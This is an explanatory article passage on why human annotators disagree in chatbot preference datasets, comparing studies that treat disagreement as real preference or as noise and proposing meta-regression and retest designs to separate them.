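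A different reading isn't always clearly a mistake. A person may read "helpful" as supportive because they want support from a chatbot. If the developer defines the word more narrowly, this person's answers will move towards everyone else's, even though they still want support. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes an extreme case from research on television violence. The researchers wrote such strict definitions that raters agreed closely, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

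Kraus and Kroll suggest using the type of task to decide what disagreement means. If annotators count words, there is one right answer, so any disagreement is error. If they identify sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs, so disagreement is information worth keeping. Tasks such as labelling images fall in between, because guidelines can define them well but some real ambiguities remain. This is a sensible starting point, and they acknowledge that subjective tasks also contain noise. But the type of task can't show how much of the disagreement on an item is noise, and one chatbot dataset may mix types of task, such as arithmetic questions and requests for poems.

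A developer can avoid some of the ambiguity by asking a more direct question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive, which leaves no abstract word to interpret. Stable disagreement on that question is better evidence that people want different things.

Even then, the preference may depend on how the developer asks. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. Someone could do this every time, which would make their answers consistent within each format but not between the two. A stronger test would change the format or wording between the two occasions as well as letting time pass.

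### What do annotators disagree about?

*Diverging Preferences* is the best-known attempt to find out why annotators disagree. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, when public datasets usually gave only one label per comparison. They listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 contested comparisons from each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new comparisons from each dataset. A comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

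| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt can be understood in more than one way | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task is said to be impossible | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
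| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes, since factors such as length, complexity and differing interpretations of the prompt influenced more than 75% of them. These factors help describe contested items, but they don't establish how much of the disagreement is real preference rather than noise.

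One reason is that the table has no comparison group. Chatbot responses often differ in length, even on items where everyone agrees. If length also differed noticeably in 38% of those items, the difference would not explain the disagreement. The three coders also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another reason is that nearly every cause in the table could also make one person's choices change over time. Someone may usually like a detailed answer but prefer a short one when they are in a hurry. Leaving out items with only slight preferences, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this, because the retest of "much better" choices showed that even strongly expressed preferences don't always last.

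In their tests, language models used as judges were as overconfident on contested items as the Bradley-Terry reward models. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73% of the comparisons annotators agreed on and 74% of the contested ones.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, and tested whether the models could pick out contested items. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested item as more contested than a random item annotators agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5.

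| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

Using only the text, the best models predicted disagreement better than chance, but with only moderate accuracy. Purely random slips, such as misclicks, would be equally likely on any item, so no model could predict them. At least some of the disagreement must therefore depend on the content. That part could still be noise, because a model can also identify comparisons so close that everyone finds them hard.

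### Treating dissent as error

Other researchers start from the opposite assumption. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, define a single true preference for each response and treat any label that differs from it as noise. They used a program called Cleanlab to flag labels that are probably wrong in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged as noise |
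|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why the rate of flagged labels is thirteen times as high in SHP as in HelpSteer. Cleanlab compares each label with a trained model's predictions, so it flags more labels when they are hard to predict, whatever the reason. For HH-RLHF, the format may be one reason. The analysis scores single responses, and its 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set, which suggests that the researchers split each comparison into a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. A good response that lost to a better one would then count as bad, and a model given only that response might predict that it is good.

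Pan and colleagues train a reward model that can ignore a set fraction of the labels, dropping those that fit worst with its predictions for responses with similar meanings. This works well if those labels are mistakes. But if a quarter of annotators reliably prefer short answers, their labels will often contradict those on similar responses, and the method will tend to discard them. It can't identify these labels as coming from a minority with a consistent preference, because it doesn't use information about who gave which label.

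*Diverging Preferences* and this paper therefore interpret similar data in opposite ways, and neither has the repeated judgements that could show which is closer to the truth. The retest results suggest that both interpretations are too strong. People change their answers too often for most disagreement to reflect differences in preference, but in the kidney study, more than half of the disagreement on controversial choices lasted two weeks.

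### Looking for causes with meta-regression

When medical trials disagree more than chance would explain, meta-analysts often look for causes with meta-regression. This adds a feature of each study, $x_j$, to the random-effects model:

$$y_j = \mu + \beta x_j + u_j + e_j$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the average change in the effect for each unit of $x$. The term $u_j$ is what remains of the real differences once $x$ is taken into account, and $e_j$ is sampling error. If the remaining differences have variance $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$, the feature explains this share of the original variance:

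$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\tau^2_{\text{res}}}{\tau^2}$$

In the thirteen trials of the BCG vaccine, adding distance from the equator to the model lowers the REML estimate of $\tau^2$ from 0.31 to 0.08, so latitude explains about three quarters of the variance between trials.

For annotators, $x_j$ could be age, native language, or the answer to a question such as "What makes a response helpful?" The five earlier annotators had averages of 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55, with an estimated $\tau^2$ of 212.5. Suppose the first three read "helpful" as informative and the last two look for something to act on. Within these groups, the averages vary less than expected from noise alone, so the estimate of $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$ is zero. How annotators read "helpful" then seems to explain all the real differences.

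With five people, this result is weak evidence. There are ten ways to divide five annotators into a group of three and a group of two, and one of them puts the two highest averages together. An irrelevant trait that divides the panel three to two therefore has a one in ten chance of appearing to explain everything. If the developer tries ten such traits that are unrelated to one another, there is a 65% chance that at least one will appear to do so. The Cochrane handbook advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies for much the same reason.

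The solution is to use many items and test whether a feature of the annotator matters more on some items than on others:

$$y_{ij} = \mu_i + J_j + \beta x_j z_i + u_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average position on item $i$, and $J_j$ is annotator $j$'s general tendency to favour the response labelled A. The feature $x_j$ might be 1 for people who say they like detailed answers and 0 for everyone else, and $z_i$ might be how much longer response A is than response B. A positive $\beta$ means that people who say they like detail are more likely than others to prefer the longer response. This model includes items that people agree on, so it provides the comparison that the table of ten causes lacks.

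One vote per person on each item is enough to estimate $\beta$, as long as the dataset identifies its annotators. But calculating $R^2$ requires repeated votes by the same person on the same item, because without them the developer can't separate the remaining differences, $u_{ij}$, from the noise, $e_{ij}$.

Meta-regression finds associations, which can mislead. Latitude and year are confounded in the BCG trials, and annotators who like detail may similarly be older or work on a different website. Medical reviewers usually have to accept such confounding because they can't rerun the trials. A developer can instead run an experiment, for example by giving a random half of the annotators a precise definition of "helpful" and letting the other half interpret the word themselves.

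*DMoERM* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers randomly divided 200 pairs of responses into two groups. Three annotators ranked the responses in one group by overall preference. For the other group, annotators first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. Annotators agreed more on the separate qualities than on overall preference judged directly, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on overall preference.

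That result could mean that annotators came to share one reading of the task, or that each of them made fewer slips. Having each annotator label some items twice would show which. Suppose people agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 65%, which makes $\tau^2$ 0.075. New instructions then raise agreement between people to 72%. If self-agreement stays at 80%, $\tau^2$ falls to 0.04, so the instructions removed almost half of the variance between annotators. If self-agreement rises to 87%, $\tau^2$ is still 0.075, so the instructions only made people more careful.
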